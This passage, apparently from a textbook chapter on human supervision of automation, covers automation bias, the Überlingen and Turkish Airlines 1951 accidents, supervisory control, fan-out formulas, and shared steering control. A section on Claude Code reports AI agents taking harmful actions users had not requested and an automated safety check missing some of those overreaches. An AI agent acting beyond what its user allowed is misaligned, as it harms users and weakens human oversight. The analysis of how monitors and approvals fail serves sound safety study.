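|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are true. The alarm is fairly accurate, but healthy checks are so common that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are real faults. Catching every fault would raise the share of true alarms only to 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 49%.

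The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common faults are where people use the alarm. If faults were present in 10% of checks, 68% of the same device's alarms would be true. A manufacturer who tests an alarm on a batch with many faults may therefore get a much better impression of it than the operator who uses it.

An operator who ignores such an alarm is not necessarily careless. If there are about five false alarms for every true one, and each wastes an hour, answering every alarm is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more harm than losing about five hours. It does in a nuclear power station, but it may not in a warehouse. An investigator who looks only at the true alarm the operator ignored will overlook the false ones.

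Silence is far more reliable. A fault is present in only 5 of the 9,410 silent checks, or about one in 1,900. An operator who stops looking for faults while the alarm is quiet will almost always be right, and so will have little experience of missing one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on a machine instead of other available evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's advice without checking it or despite contradictory information.

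*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computerised aid in a simulated flight task. Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map and when gauges moved into a red zone. There were 100 of these events in eight sessions of just over eight minutes.

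Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and other instruments always were. The aid failed to announce six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

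Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better than those without it, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. On the 88 events where the aid worked, they gave about 83 correct responses and the others about 72, a gain of about eleven. Where it failed, they gave about six fewer. The aid was therefore worth having unless errors made when it failed were nearly twice as serious as errors made when it worked. In a cockpit they might be, if the aid tends to fail in the unusual situations where a mistake is most dangerous. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a serious warning about cockpit design, but the participants were students earning course credit, with no lives at risk.

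The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it despite underrating it, so too much trust cannot be the whole explanation. A review by Alberdi (2009) argues that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people miss events that an alerting system also misses, and can lead to remedies that address only some of the causes. A student who looks at the gauges less often because the aid usually announces trouble may be dividing her attention sensibly. The commission errors are harder to defend, because the students knew that the instruments were always right. Skitka's report distinguishes two possible explanations for these errors: people may not look at the other evidence, or they may give it too little weight. Better displays might help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

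The usual remedies have had mixed results. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that two-person crews were as prone to errors of omission and commission as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, which fits Alberdi's doubts about training. Feeling accountable may help, since Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors.

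### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. Both were flying at about 36,000 feet under the direction of an air traffic controller in Zurich, and both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and advises pilots how to avoid them. TCAS first gives a warning ("traffic, traffic"). If the danger persists, it recommends a climb or a descent, which the pilots must fly themselves.

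The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's air-accident investigators.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells them to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS tells them to climb, as they begin to descend | TCAS tells them to descend, and they do |
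| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS tells them to descend faster |
| 13 | | They report their descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 8 | TCAS tells them to climb faster | |

Only the Tupolev crew received conflicting instructions. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction interrupted the discussion and seemed to settle it.

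The Tupolev crew had control in the sense that they could change the outcome in time. TCAS allows pilots five seconds to respond, and the crew had 36. But they lacked a good way to tell whether TCAS or the controller was right. They had seen the other aircraft's lights, but nobody can judge height reliably from lights at night. The controller also told them that the traffic was ahead to their right when it was to their left.

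The controller had no automatic display of TCAS instructions, and TCAS did not take his instructions into account. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance had removed the visual conflict warning from his radar display, and he was trying to coordinate another aircraft's landing over a faulty telephone. The BFU calculated that he would have had to tell the Tupolev to descend a minute earlier than he did to keep the two aircraft properly separated.

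The crew followed a human adviser over a machine that was right, so the collision was not a case of automation bias, and training them to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped. A TCAS instruction is half of a joint plan, because the two aircraft's computers choose opposite directions. By descending, the Tupolev crew moved into the space that the plan had given to the Boeing. TCAS can reverse its instructions if the situation changes, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction, and these two descended almost level with each other.

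The BFU lists two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS instruction. It also blames contradictory rules and poor management of the control centre. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the BFU report criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, more widely than any other party, and Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

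### When advice becomes command

TCAS is advisory under the definition of the five modes because the aircraft does not manoeuvre until a pilot acts. The Tupolev's flight manual likewise called the response to "climb, climb" a recommendation to the crew, and it described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. But it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, so a crew given conflicting instructions by TCAS and air traffic control could find support in the manual for following either.

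The BFU considered "recommendation" the wrong word for such an instruction. It accepted in principle that pilots should have the final say, but argued that they have no better basis for a decision than TCAS. Three months after the collision, it urged the International Civil Aviation Organization to require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would be too dangerous.

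Under a rule like that, TCAS selects the action and the pilot mainly carries it out. There is a strong case for this with TCAS, because each crew's safety depends on the other crew following its instructions. The case is much weaker for a doctor choosing a treatment, because the patient gains nothing merely from other doctors following the same software.

Time pressure can have the same effect without any rule. Pilots have about two and a half seconds to respond to a TCAS instruction to descend faster, which is enough time to obey it but not to check it. Advice leaves a person a real choice only if they have something else to compare it with and enough time to do so.

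Penalties put a less obvious pressure on crews, who had reason to fear ignoring either TCAS or the controller. American guidance from 2001, which the BFU quotes, told crews that by not responding to TCAS they "effectively" took responsibility for safe operation. The manufacturer's guide, however, warned that pilots might hesitate to leave their assigned height for "fear of later scrutiny by authorities".

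Suppose a doctor thinks a computer's recommendation is 60% likely to be wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, she expects a reprimand. If she overrules it and it is right, she expects to lose her job, which she considers ten times worse. If a reprimand counts as 1 and losing her job counts as 10, her expected penalty is 0.6 for following the advice and 4 for overruling it. If she considers only the penalties to herself, she will follow the advice until she is about 91% sure it is wrong.

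## Supervisory control

A supervisor may touch the controls for only a few minutes in a shift, so whether she can still change the outcome depends largely on what she does the rest of the time.

### Sheridan's five functions

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who helped devise the ten-level scale, divided a supervisor's work into five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Suppose an operator on a ship has to inspect a seabed pipeline with an underwater vehicle that can follow a pipe by itself.

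She first plans which stretch to inspect, how close to go, and when to give up. She then teaches the computer the plan as instructions it can carry out, such as a route, a distance of two metres and a minimum battery level. While the vehicle works, she monitors it and may adjust a setting, such as increasing the distance to three metres in murky water, but the vehicle still steers itself. If it starts following the wrong pipe, she intervenes in its control loop to stop the task, start another or steer by hand. Afterwards she learns from the dive and plans the next one differently.

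Sheridan and Hennessy arrange these functions in three loops with different delays. Monitoring and adjusting form the fastest loop, which might take seconds here. Intervening leads back to new instructions, perhaps within minutes, and learning leads back to planning over days or months. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) points out that the need for monitoring and intervening depends on the quality of the planning and instruction. If the operator forgets to enter a minimum battery level, she will have to watch the battery herself.

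A supervisor has to realise that something is wrong and work out what it is before she can intervene. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, later listed discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate function, and his retrospective for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) lists diagnosing problems. Detecting and diagnosing a problem often takes most of the available time. The operator may be able to stop the vehicle in a second but need five minutes to notice that it is following the wrong pipe.

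How closely the supervisor watches the vehicle depends on how much she trusts it. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that her behaviour depends on how trustworthy she thinks the vehicle is, which may differ from how trustworthy it really is. If she distrusts a reliable vehicle, she will waste time checking it, and if her distrust is strong enough, she will prefer to do the job by hand.

### Approving, watching and handling exceptions

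The operator can supervise the same dive in three ways. She can approve each action before the vehicle takes it. She can watch the vehicle act and stop it if necessary. Or she can do other work and handle exceptions, which are situations the vehicle alerts her to because it cannot deal with them.

Approval works only if the operator reads each request properly. Watching works only if she notices trouble without being prompted, and handling exceptions works only if the vehicle detects that it is in trouble. Drone researchers call approval "management by consent". They usually use "management by exception" for something closer to watching, the veto at level 6 of the ten-level scale.

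Chen and colleagues review several comparisons of consent and veto. In a survey by Olson and Sarter, most airline pilots preferred consent in normal conditions because it gave them more control. They preferred a veto when they were busy or short of time, or when the task was very complex or not very important. But in a later simulation by Olson and Sarter, pilots under time pressure often failed to detect conflicts before consenting, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

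Experiments with simulated drones have not settled whether it is better for operators to approve each automated action or to have a veto. Ruff and colleagues found in 2002 that operators who approved each action destroyed more targets per missile and lost fewer drones, although they worked harder because they double-checked a machine that was right 95% of the time. In 2004 the same group found no significant advantage for approval. Operators with a veto also felt busier as time pressure increased, although the researchers had expected the veto to relieve them.

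### How many machines one person can supervise

An operator whose vehicle rarely needs her has time to supervise others. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate how many from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore it. The number of machines, which they call fan-out, is

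machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each vehicle can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the operator can supervise 20/4 + 1 = 6 vehicles. She attends to one while the other five run by themselves. Each vehicle needs her for 4 minutes out of every 24, so six fill her time.

The formula assumes that she attends to a vehicle the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a machine spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because she has not noticed the problem:

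machines = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With one minute of waiting before each interaction, the answer falls to 20/(4 + 1) + 1 = 5. The formula counts this minute as part of the operator's time. That makes sense if she is idle because she hasn't noticed that a vehicle needs her, but less sense if she is busy with another vehicle, since that work is already counted as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result only as an upper limit.

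They tested the idea on 12 people, most with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated attack drones. Waiting time caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in a queue. Including the waiting time cut the predicted number of drones by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The smallest cut came with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version pointed out busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule, and its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so comparisons between versions are rough.

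Several other assumptions fail in practice:

- **The operator can work without a break.** Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Four vehicles would keep this operator busy for 67% of the time, and five for 83%.
- **Machines need help at different times.** If two vehicles call together, one waits four minutes. A storm could put all six in trouble at once.
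- **Interaction time stays the same as machines are added.** Olsen and Goodrich expect it to rise, because the operator has to remember what each machine was doing.
- **Neglect time depends only on the machine.** It also depends on when the operator thinks the machine will need her.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) examines the last assumption. It separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time its supervisor believes it can, and reports that the two most common formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle. Suppose the operator checks each vehicle after 10 minutes, although it could run for 20. By the simple formula she can supervise only three, since 10/4 + 1 is 3.5. If she thinks each vehicle can run for 30 minutes, one may be in trouble for 10 minutes before she checks it.

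A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen it just by slowing a robot down, because the robot then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The operator could then supervise more robots, but each would do less.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Supervising even one machine can be difficult. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. She wrote mainly about process plants but also drew examples from aircraft.

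Bainbridge's argument starts with designers who consider operators unreliable and automate as much of the operators' work as possible. Operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. She argued that automation erodes the abilities needed for both.

Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new target level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. The judgement of when and how strongly to correct fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and they may not know enough about the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30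 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency allows no such preparation.

Bainbridge cited vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the plant uses a computer because it can process more factors faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

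Bainbridge concluded that a more advanced system may depend more on its operator, and that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the most spending on operator training. She also suspected that the need for this training was not yet obvious because the first supervisors had learned their skills by running plants by hand, which their successors would not do.

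Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator, although no simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Where a process can stop cheaply and safely, she thought it should stop by itself. The argument for keeping operators in practice is therefore much stronger for an aircraft, which has to keep flying, than for a conveyor belt.

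The claim about skills has some experimental support. Chen and colleagues describe a simulation by Manzey and others in which an automated aid diagnosed faults and was occasionally wrong. The aid improved performance overall, but about half of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those with the most automation did worse when they had to return to manual work. The overall improvement also matters, because a plant whose operators are out of practice may still be safer than one with skilled operators if it fails much less often. Bainbridge mainly warns against counting on the supervisor as a reliable last defence.

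In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply her idea to the profession's own remedies. They argue that training, procedures and design can also increase the problems they are meant to solve.

### Mode confusion

A supervisor also has to know what the machine is set to do. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines a mode as a system's manner of behaving. An autopilot may hold a height in one mode and follow a path down to the runway in another. These machine modes differ from the five control modes, since the autopilot can switch between machine modes while the pilot remains its supervisor.

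Large systems have several components, each in its own mode. If an autopilot has five modes and the autothrottle, which controls the engines, has four, there are up to 20 combinations. Degani and colleagues attribute mode confusion to three difficulties: identifying the current mode, understanding what the machine does in that mode, and predicting what will happen when the mode changes. Displays often show the current mode, but this may not be enough. In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, pilots noticed only 1 of 32 unexpected mode changes.

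### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The captain was instructing a first officer who was new to the airline, and a third pilot was there to point out anything they missed. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

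The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one wrongly read −8 feet but did not register a fault. The autothrottle used the left altimeter and switched to its "retard flare" mode, which cuts the engines to idle just before touchdown and normally starts below 27 feet. The autopilot used the right altimeter, which was working, and kept following the path to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on that path.

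The heights and speeds in the table come from the Board, except for the height at which the engines went to idle, which comes from a diagram in AeroSafety World (2010).

| Height | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2,000 feet | The autothrottle cut the engines to idle, and "RETARD" appeared on the pilots' displays |
| 1,000 feet | The crew had not finished preparing to land, so the airline's rules required them to abandon the approach, but they continued |
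| 750 feet | The speed fell below the 144 knots they had selected |
| 460 feet | The control column shook to warn that the wings would soon lose lift |
| About 350 feet | The crew applied full power nine seconds after the warning, but the aircraft had already stalled |

For a while the idle engines looked normal, because air traffic control had brought the aircraft in above the usual path and it had to slow down and descend anyway. The crew could see "RETARD", but neither their manuals nor their training explained that a faulty left altimeter could affect the autothrottle while the right autopilot was flying. They had a better chance of noticing the speed. At 126 knots, the frame around the speed reading changed colour and began to flash, and another display showed the nose much too high. The Board found that nobody was watching speed and attitude closely during the last 24 seconds or so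 before the stall warning. Two of the pilots were still working through the landing checklist, and the third was passing messages to and from the cabin crew.

The pilots could still have saved the aircraft when the warning began. The first officer immediately pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over the controls, apparently interrupting him. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the throttles back to idle. The captain then disconnected it but did not add power at first. This supports Bainbridge's point about practice, since the first officer had recently trained for such warnings, while the rules had not required the captain to practise for them in years.

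The slower loop of learning and planning had also failed. Turkish Airlines had been raising altimeter faults with Boeing since 2001. In 2004, Boeing's safety review board discussed two cases in which the same false readings had cut the engines, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. It decided this was not a safety problem, partly on the grounds that pilots had adequate warnings and could intervene in time. Pilots reported only some of the faults. Two other crews had similar trouble shortly before the crash but did not report it, because it did not recur on the return flight and nobody could reproduce it on the ground.

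The Board concluded that the altimeter fault led to the loss of speed, and that the crew failed to monitor the speed and to recover properly. It also thought Boeing should have told airlines about the danger. Boeing had relied on pilots to catch a fault without making sure they knew about it.

### Permission prompts for AI agents

AI agents have brought back supervision by approval on a large scale. Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the company made an automated check the default for most individual and team plans in August. The check is an AI model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous and allows the rest.

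To compare people with the automated check, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew the study was about coding and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

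| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 14% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both for every command would have blocked 943, only six more than the check alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This decline fits Bainbridge's point about vigilance, although testers who got through 50 prompts may also have worked faster or less carefully from the start.

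The check's false alarms also matter, because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, in which the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had approved. An attentive user has an advantage here because she knows what she meant to allow.

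In ordinary use, people approved 97% of single prompts. When Claude Code presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. The high approval rate for single prompts does not by itself prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer there was always to refuse.

One reason may be that a plan describes the work in terms of the user's own goal, and she sees it before she has approved dozens of other requests. In Sheridan's terms, she is still planning when she reviews a plan, whereas she is monitoring when she answers single prompts. This suggests that review works better when people see fewer and larger decisions. But the 39% shows only that people engage with plans, not how well they catch dangers in them. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another design, and nobody hid a dangerous step in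 these plans to test whether users would find it.

The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Each saw only one altered prompt, so the results cannot distinguish testers who approve everything from those who had one lapse, or show whether a tester would become more careful after a mistake. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and both people and the check might do worse with subtle ones. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was introducing the check as a feature.

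Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose which mode to use and may have used the two for different kinds of work. Manual approval also often involves less review than its name suggests, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

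Under the new default, the user handles exceptions. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who reviews only those changes will see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one.

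## Interactive control

Under interactive control, either the person or the machine can take the initiative, so the two can steer the same vehicle in different directions at once. The vehicle's designers have to decide in advance what happens when the two inputs conflict.

### Sharing and trading

In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, an operator and a computer share control of a mechanical arm if they move it together. If the operator moves it for the first metre and the computer moves it for the next, they trade control.

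Trading control is interactive only if either the human or the automation can start the exchange. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) similarly distinguishes human-initiative control, in which the operator presses a button to switch, from mixed-initiative control, in which the robot may also switch. When the driver of a level 2 car takes the wheel because the car is drifting, she is performing the supervisory function that Sheridan called intervening. A level 3 car trades control interactively because it can signal her to take the driving back. When control is traded interactively, an investigator has to find out whether the driver or the car started each exchange, as well as which of them was driving.

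Researchers do not always use the two terms in the same way. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, credit both to Sheridan and Verplank but swap their meanings. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching mathematically as an extreme form of sharing, in which one party has all the control.

### Two forces on one wheel

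The force-sharing steering wheel is an example of haptic (touch-based) shared control. The driver may feel the motor's pull before she notices the car drifting. Wang and colleagues call this direct sharing because the steering wheel still steers the car.

With indirect sharing, a computer reads the position of the steering wheel, combines it with its own plan, and sends the result to the front wheels electronically. The car may therefore turn while the driver holds the wheel straight. The driver learns what the computer contributed only when the car moves, unless the designer adds another signal.

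A driver can overpower a haptic steering wheel only if the designer limits the motor's torque. If she can comfortably apply ten newton-metres and the motor no more than three, she will win whenever she notices the pull and resists it. If the motor can apply twenty, she can feel what it is doing but cannot stop it. The drawback of a weak motor is that it cannot stop her from steering into a lorry by mistake.

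*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) traces persistent problems with automation to poor mutual understanding between people and machines. According to the paper, design guidelines commonly agree that people should interact with the automation continuously and keep final authority over it. A haptic steering wheel can meet both requirements because the same force steers the car and informs the driver. But the driver has to keep her hands on the wheel, so she loses much of the chance to rest that automation might have given her.

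The same idea appears outside driving. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) surveys 55 systems in which a person and an AI control something together. In one, a knee-surgery robot called Acrobot, the surgeon moves the cutting tool and the robot pushes back if she tries to cut outside a predefined region. In another, a drawing aid called dePENd, a magnet drags the user's pen along a line, but the user can still wiggle the pen to make the line wavy or lift it to leave gaps.

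### Blending two commands

With indirect sharing, the computer needs a rule for combining the two commands. A common one is a weighted average:

u = a·(human input) + (1 − a)·(machine input)

Here u is the command the vehicle carries out, and a is the person's share of control, from 0 (full machine control) to 1 (full human control). The share can be fixed or change from moment to moment. The robot in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* used a fixed share of 0.5, so the operator's joypad and the robot's obstacle-avoidance software counted equally.

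Averaging works well if the two commands are similar. If the person steers 10 degrees left and the machine 6 degrees left, equal shares give 8 degrees left, which is probably fine. But suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead, and the person steers 10 degrees left to get round it while the machine steers 10 degrees right. Counting left as positive,

u = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

and the vehicle drives straight into the obstacle. Either command would have avoided it.

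Unequal shares prevent a collision only if they are unequal enough. In this example u is 20a − 10 degrees. If the vehicle has to turn at least 6 degrees to get past on either side, it passes on the left when a is 0.8 or more, passes on the right when a is 0.2 or less, and collides when a is in between.

The safe directions form two separate groups with the obstacle between them, so the average of one direction from each group can lead into the obstacle. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) shows mathematically that blending two safe paths can produce an unsafe one. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. A blended system could pass a long series of trials only because the person and the machine kept choosing the same side.

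*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) used computer-generated test scenarios to look for such failures. It found collisions even when the human input was nearly optimal, including cases where the human and robot inputs would each have avoided the obstacle, but on opposite sides. Even so, *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes linear blending as still one of the most widely used ways of combining commands.

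Several remedies adjust how control is shared between the person and the robot. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), the robot estimates how well the most likely of its known goals explains the person's movements. If the fit is poor, the robot gives her more control, because she may be pursuing a goal outside that set. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for people who correct a robot as it learns from them, increases the person's share of control when her command differs from the robot's, when the robot is uncertain, or when she makes a large movement.

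In the obstacle example, BlenDAgger's rule would give the person more control, since the two commands point in opposite directions. However, it changes the shares gradually so that she can adapt, and a share that rises from 0 to 1 must pass through the dangerous range between 0.2 and 0.8. The vehicle is safe only if the change is complete before it reaches the obstacle. The rule also treats a person who disagrees with the machine as right, so if she is steering towards a pedestrian she has not seen, it reduces the machine's share when she needs its help.

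A safety constraint handles the pedestrian better. The 2026 framework uses control barrier functions, which are mathematical limits that rule out any command, whether from the person or the machine, that would lead out of a safe region. They can protect only against obstacles that the machine has detected. Generalized shared control considers several possible plans for each party, instead of the single plan assumed in ordinary blending, and looks for a safe course on which the two largely agree. Here it might find that passing on the left suits the person and is almost as good for the machine.

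The computer can also choose between the user's command and its own instead of mixing them. Cimolino and Graham describe powered wheelchairs that obey the user until the computer judges that she has made a mistake, and then follow the computer's command. Switching in this way never produces an average that neither party chose, but the user has no control while the computer's command is being followed.

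### Act, ask or stay silent

A blending rule determines how to combine a person's command with a machine's, but not whether the machine should contribute at all. This second problem is easier to see in office software, where a person may be working well on her own. Researchers call an arrangement mixed-initiative if either the person or the machine can start something. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of three essays, describes an early example, AIDE, a statistics program that suggested ways to explore data and also took directions from its user.

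*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for deciding when a program should step in. Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she would want to arrange a meeting. It could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing. LookOut learned to estimate this probability from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

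The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. The values below are invented for illustration and range from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best.

| | The user wants the action | She does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If p is the probability that she wants the action, the expected utilities are:

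act: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p

ask: 0.8 × p + 0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.2p

do nothing: 0.3 × p + 0.8 × (1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

Asking is better than doing nothing when 0.6 + 0.2p exceeds 0.8 − 0.5p, that is, when p is above about 0.29. Acting is better than asking when p exceeds 0.6 + 0.2p, that is, when p is above 0.75. The machine should therefore do nothing when p is below about 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75. At p = 0.5, for instance, asking is worth 0.7, doing nothing 0.55 and acting 0.5.

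If the machine could not ask, it should act whenever p was above about 0.53. Being able to ask therefore lets the user decide cases where p is between 0.53 and 0.75, which the machine would otherwise have decided. She decides more cases when mistakes are more serious. For example, if an unwanted action sent money to the wrong person and was worth −4 instead of 0, the machine should act without asking only if it was at least about 96% sure.

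The rule's results depend on the numbers put into it. A machine that estimates p at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6 will act when it should have asked, and the user will have no warning. The values also reflect somebody's judgement of how bad each mistake is. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Whoever sets the threshold for acting decides in advance how many unwanted actions to accept, even if a computer carries out each one.

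### An experiment with haptic and traded steering

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared haptic with traded control in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The 24 participants, students and researchers aged 23 to 36, wore virtual reality headsets and steered a car along a two-lane country road. The car kept to 50 km/h by itself, and the participants had no pedals. They had to overtake nine slower vehicles by moving into the opposite lane, where five other vehicles were approaching.

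After one manual drive, each participant completed eight short drives with automation, four in each mode, in random order. In the haptic mode, the driver and the motor could turn the wheel at the same time. In the traded mode, the motor stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, roughly what a small apple hung from the rim would produce. It began to resume steering once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second. This version of trading is a borderline case of interactive control because the motor resumed without the driver's command but could not do so while she was steering.

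During every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him. Participants knew that the system might make dangerous mistakes and that they would have to intervene. The table compares their behaviour in the two modes. Time to collision is how long the car would have taken to hit the motorcyclist if both had kept the same speed and direction.

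| Measure | Haptic compared with traded control | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Greatest force on the wheel | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision | Longer | 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher | 1.37 |
| Conflict between forces, steering reversals, jerkiness, distance from the machine's path | No clear difference | 0.10 or less |

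The two largest differences are the hardest to interpret, because George and colleagues had to define reactions and takeovers differently in each mode. A driver took over in the traded mode when her force on the wheel passed the threshold, and in the haptic mode when her force began to oppose the motor's. Someone already pressing lightly on the haptic wheel might therefore count as reacting as soon as the motor changed direction. Time to collision was defined the same way in both modes, so it is better evidence that haptic control was safer here, although the difference was modest.

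Participants also rated each drive from 1 to 10. They tended to give haptic control higher scores for having enough control, understanding the car, working with it, safety and trust. Their scores for feeling responsible were fairly high and about equal in both modes. George and colleagues had not predicted any of these differences and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the ratings need confirmation in another experiment.

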